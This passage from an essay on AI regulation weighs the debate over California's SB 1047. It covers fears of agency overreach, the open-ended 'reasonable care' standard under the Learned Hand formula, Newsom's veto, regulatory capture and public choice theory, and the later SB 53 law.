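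Alexander supported the bill but took Hanania's warning seriously. State officials would advise companies on which tests to run, and Alexander accepted that the same law could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it. He expected the officials to recommend the kind of testing every major laboratory except Meta already did. He also thought the bill's wording was much clearer than that of comparable rules for medicine or aerospace.

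Will Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found this naive. He argued that an agency can cause trouble without being run by idiots, because a well-intentioned but aggressive one will also test the limits of its authority. He cited the Food and Drug Administration, which had tried to regulate tobacco under its powers over drugs and medical devices.

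The tobacco case doesn't entirely support him. The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA in 2000, and the agency gained power over tobacco only when Congress passed a law in 2009. Rinehart acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have restrained agencies further. But those decisions concern federal agencies interpreting federal law, so they would have done little to limit a California agency interpreting a California law.

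His better argument concerns the word "reasonable". He quotes a reader of Alexander's blog who applied the Learned Hand formula, a traditional test for negligence. Under the formula, a company has to take any precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident it would prevent multiplied by the loss. If AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying a world economy worth $100 trillion, any precaution costing up to $10 trillion is reasonable. The reader admitted this exact case would never reach a court, because nobody would be left to sue.

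The example is exaggerated, because few precautions would remove the whole risk. But even one that reduced it by a thousandth of a percentage point would justify spending up to $1 billion, which is more than the hundreds of millions of dollars Alexander expected a GPT-5-level model to cost. A duty of reasonable care has no obvious upper limit when the possible loss is this large.

Supporters of SB 1047 had a good reply to fears of broad government control, since the bill would not have let California decide which companies could build AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that the $100 million threshold protected startups. He also objected that critics could use their slippery slope argument against any AI regulation.

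*Griggs* changed what counted as discrimination under civil rights law, but not which employers the law covered. A high cost threshold would likewise have kept small companies out of SB 1047 without stopping officials from demanding more and more of the large ones. Disparate impact gives officials so much power because Title VII covers every employer with at least 15 workers, including many that can't afford a long legal fight. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a handful of very rich companies that could challenge every ruling.

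Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This supports the slippery-slope argument to some extent, because he wanted wider coverage before the narrow version had become law. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* welcomed the veto for a different reason. It described the bill as sweeping, with little-debated provisions on whistleblowers, public computing and checks on data center customers.

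### Bad incentives in companies and in government

Public choice theory applies to AI companies as well as to officials. A lab that releases a dangerous model first can keep most of the profit, while the public bears most of any damage. Leaving the industry unregulated doesn't keep it out of politics. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), technology leaders are spending tens of millions of dollars through political committees to shape AI policy, while employee groups with much smaller budgets push for stronger oversight.

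The usual public choice reply is that the same money would influence any new regulator. Hanania hasn't made this argument about AI, but it follows from the theory. The argument is stronger against licensing than against disclosure rules. Companies have good reason to court an agency that licenses each new model, because its officials can grant favors. Officials have much less opportunity to do so under a rule that every large developer must publish its safety tests.

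The fight over SB 1047 doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome safety rules that mainly protect them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, though Anthropic came to view it more favorably after amendments. Alexander had also estimated that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a leading model, which is too little to keep out a rival that could afford the training. Companies that oppose a law can still later capture the agency that enforces it, but the bill was vetoed, so nobody knows whether that would have happened here.

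Lawmakers can also repair bad regulation, as Hanania himself believes. He writes in the introduction to the Heriot interview that "all is not hopeless" and that civil rights law can be changed. His book is partly a plan for changing it, since a president can undo much of the system by executive order. But he also explains why this took so long. President Reagan wanted to end affirmative action rules for federal contractors, and as Alexander recounts in *Book Review*, fellow Republicans such as Bob Dole talked him out of it because they feared accusations of racism.

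AI rules have so far been easier to undo. Biden's order used the same computing threshold as SB 1047 to decide which models developers had to report to the government. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* notes that Trump repealed the order, which had lasted less than 15 months. In 2025, California replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53, a more modest law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

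According to public choice theory, regulations become harder to remove as more people depend on them for work. Companies hire compliance staff, consultants sell audits, and officials build careers on enforcement. Few people depend on AI regulation in this way yet, so its short history is little guide to how easily a future government could repeal an AI law after twenty years. Legislators could reduce the danger by giving any new AI law an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to win the argument again to renew it.
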